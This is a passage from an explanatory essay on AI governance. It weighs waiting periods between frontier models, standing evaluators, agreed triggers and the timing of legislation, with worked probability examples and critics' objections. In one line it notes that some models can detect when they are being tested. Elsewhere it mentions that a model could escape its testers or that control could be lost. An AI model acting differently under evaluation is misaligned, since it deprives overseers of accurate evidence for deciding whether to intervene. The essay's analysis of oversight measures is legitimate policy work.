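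Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) is more specific about what a government would need. It assumes that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within fifteen years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because even a small improvement in how the transition goes would be worth far more than the money spent. They expect that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action" will have closed.

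Under Winter and Bullock's plan, companies would report sensitive facts about their models to a government agency, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Officials would practise testing models before release. A "reserve corps" of experts from private companies would be ready to advise the government in an emergency. Agencies would also set up secure ways to share information and start using them now, because Winter and Bullock think it would be impossible to arrange them at short notice.

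In September a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a paper on the "intelligence explosion" that automated AI research might cause. According to the Greek news site Infocom, they think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less. They also say the explosion may never happen, because of limited hardware, research tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns.

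The paper has three priorities for governments:

- **Visibility.** Auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and when they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions.
- **Control of acceleration.** Governments could limit how fast capabilities grow and interrupt dangerous experiments. Countries could also agree on a pace, with ways to verify that everyone keeps to it.
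- **Preparation.** Governments would have contingency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. Citizens would have ways to document and challenge harmful uses.

A limit on how fast capabilities grow would restrict developers a great deal, so it needs stronger evidence than visibility and contingency plans do, which would restrict them very little.

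### A legal wait between one model and the next

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible American legislation that would require a developer that had finished a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would probably be exempt. The agency would also set capability thresholds in advance and block models that crossed them without the required safeguards.

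Anthropic's own rule is to wait only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Suppose there were no wait, and each new model halved the time needed to build the next. If the first took four months, the fourth would take two weeks and the fifth about one week. A month-long review of the third model would end after the fifth had arrived. With a 60-day wait, outsiders would have two months to examine each new model before it could speed up research, and the agency could extend the wait if they found a problem. The wait would also replace a deadline that could come at any time with a known date, so people could safely consult until shortly before it.

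A longer wait protects more of the consultation. Suppose the window would last six months on average without a wait, and a review takes 30 days. The window then has a 15% chance of closing during the review. If the only danger is that the new model will speed up research, a 14-day wait cuts this chance to about 8%, and a 60-day wait removes it.

During the wait, thieves could still steal the new model, or it could escape from its testers. American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to a passage that Hot Air quotes.

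Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research would continue during each wait with the best AI already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

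Gould and Bostock point out that this is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They find that each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule but only 2.1 under the 60-day rule. If the ratio is no better for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting at least 174 days. Four months may be too short to solve alignment but long enough to decide whether to extend the wait. The agency's power to extend it may therefore matter more than the number of days in the original law.

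The delay could do great harm if the danger turned out to be small. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would have ended death immediately, which is very unlikely, a 126-day delay would lead to the deaths of about 21 million people now alive, at most. Even then, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

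### Making consultation faster

A wait gives people more time to consult, but they can also consult faster if they prepare before there is any alarm.

Suppose a government sees an alarming test result and needs 13 weeks to decide whether to order a slowdown. It spends six weeks appointing advisers and giving them access to the companies, three weeks arguing about what evidence would justify an order, three weeks drafting one, and one week waiting for the advisers to judge the evidence. If the window closes in six months on average, the formula from the worked decision, S = exp(−closing rate × t), gives a 61% chance that it is still open after 13 weeks. If the government has done the first 12 weeks of work beforehand, it needs only one week, and the chance is 96%.

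| What the government has ready | Weeks needed | Chance the window is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 61% |
| A standing body with access to the companies | 7 | 76% |
| A standing body and agreed triggers | 4 | 86% |
| A standing body, agreed triggers and a drafted order | 1 | 96% |

Some standing arrangements are already under way. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The White House has also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials who already know whom to call can find out within hours whether the other side has seen the same danger, although a hotline can't settle a disagreement.

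An agreed trigger is a rule that a particular result will lead to a particular response. It saves time. It also reduces the unilateralist's curse, because people choose the trigger before they know who will be most alarmed, so the most frightened person can't set it alone. The trigger also needs to cover unclear results, since some models can already detect when they are being tested.

Governments can draft an order while testers are still collecting evidence. If the results are reassuring, some lawyers will have wasted a few weeks.

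The time saved by preparing can change the decision. Someone who gives a drastic act a 60% chance of being good, and thinks the possible gain is ten times the possible loss, should accept at most a 7% risk of missing the window to get a perfect verdict. That person should act at once if consultation takes 13 weeks, which carries a 39% risk, but should consult first if it takes one week, which carries a 4% risk.

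Advisers who hurry will make more mistakes, but speed can make up for many of them. If the possible gain equals the possible loss, one week's advice that is right 75% of the time is worth about as much as 13 weeks' advice that is right 95% of the time.

The preparations also take time. If they took six months, there would be a 63% chance that the window closed before they were done. Anyone who takes the shortest forecasts seriously should therefore start with something rough, such as a list of advisers who have agreed to be on call and a two-page draft order, and improve it later.

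### The case for delaying legislation

Option value can also be a reason to delay legislation. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, treats regulation as an option that a regulator can use now or keep until it knows more. A new law should therefore be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. Rinehart thinks the best response to a fast-moving new technology is often to wait and see where problems arise.

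Early rules can become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock, who share this worry, cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released leading models that had apparently cost less than $6 million to train.

A bill that Anthropic is said to have drafted may have the opposite fault. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warns that this threshold would eventually catch small startups. A critic quoted by Hot Air puts today's frontier at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold. Winter and Bullock would avoid both faults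 by letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly.

Waiting keeps the option to legislate only if legislators can still use it when the evidence arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares American political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Congress needed a year to pass a law after the danger became clear, and the time left to act averaged six months, Congress would have only a 14% chance of passing the law in time. If the time left averaged ten years, the chance would be about 90%, and Rinehart's advice would look much better. Much of the dispute about early legislation is therefore about how soon takeoff will come.

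Rinehart replies that the government already has plenty of powers, including consumer protection law, product recalls, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. But consumer protection and recalls mostly concern products that reach customers, so they would do little about a model that a company used only to build its successor.

He also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Detection requires inspectors and reports, so his argument supports much of what Winter and Bullock propose. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose analysis appears in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, also favours steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

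Congress can also close off options by preventing others from legislating. In 2025 it considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban or to pass much legislation of its own to replace the state laws. A real policy of waiting would leave the states free to act and put an expiry date on any early federal law, so that it lapsed if the danger did not appear.

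Another worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that their proposed measures are mostly ways to gather information, and that elected politicians should oversee the regulators. This is a good defence of reporting rules and whistleblower protection, but a weaker one of Amodei's proposal, since an agency that can block training could stop a harmless model.

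### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks thinks the companies are asking for rules that would benefit them. In a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need neither permission nor an antitrust exemption. He said demanding their preferred regulations first would "look like blackmail".

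The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden new companies most, because only large ones can easily afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants more regulation than Sacks does, but he too objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning the race.

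Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, and Anthropic has since delayed its next pretraining run. But one company can't make another slow down, or stop a third from catching up. Amodei also rejects one benefit that Sacks suspects the companies of wanting, saying that obeying the new law should not protect them from liability for harm they cause. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval.

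The objection that the rules would help incumbents is more convincing for some rules than for others. An audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which favours the large one. A waiting period mainly restricts whoever has just built the most capable model, making it harder for them to turn a small advantage quickly into a large one. Companies well behind the frontier would not have to wait.

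Even honest evaluators are likely to make the same mistakes if they share funders, friends and former employers. That is a reason to choose the members of a standing body more widely and to have the government pay them. Amodei would allow evaluators to come directly from the government.

### Preparation as an excuse

Preparing to slow down can also become a way to avoid slowing down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, but Scientific American found it short on specifics. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that measures which only keep options open were not enough, yet five months later he was still offering only "an early outline" of possible legislation. Some AI safety experts think his proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,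 Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Preparations can also look more complete than they are. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. In the example above, if the standing body had to negotiate for access for six weeks after the alarm, the consultation would take seven weeks instead of one, and the chance that the window was still open would fall from 96% to 76%.

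Governments could find such gaps with a drill. They could announce a mock alarm, ask the evaluators for a verdict and count the days until an order was ready to sign. If the order still took ten weeks after several months of preparation, critics would have good evidence that little had changed.

Developers can also slow down while governments prepare, as Christiano recommends, which makes the preparations more likely to be ready in time. A published trigger also makes it harder to excuse putting off a slowdown any further. A company that agreed in July to stop training if its model passed a certain test could still break its word in December, but it would have to explain why it changed its mind just when stopping became expensive.
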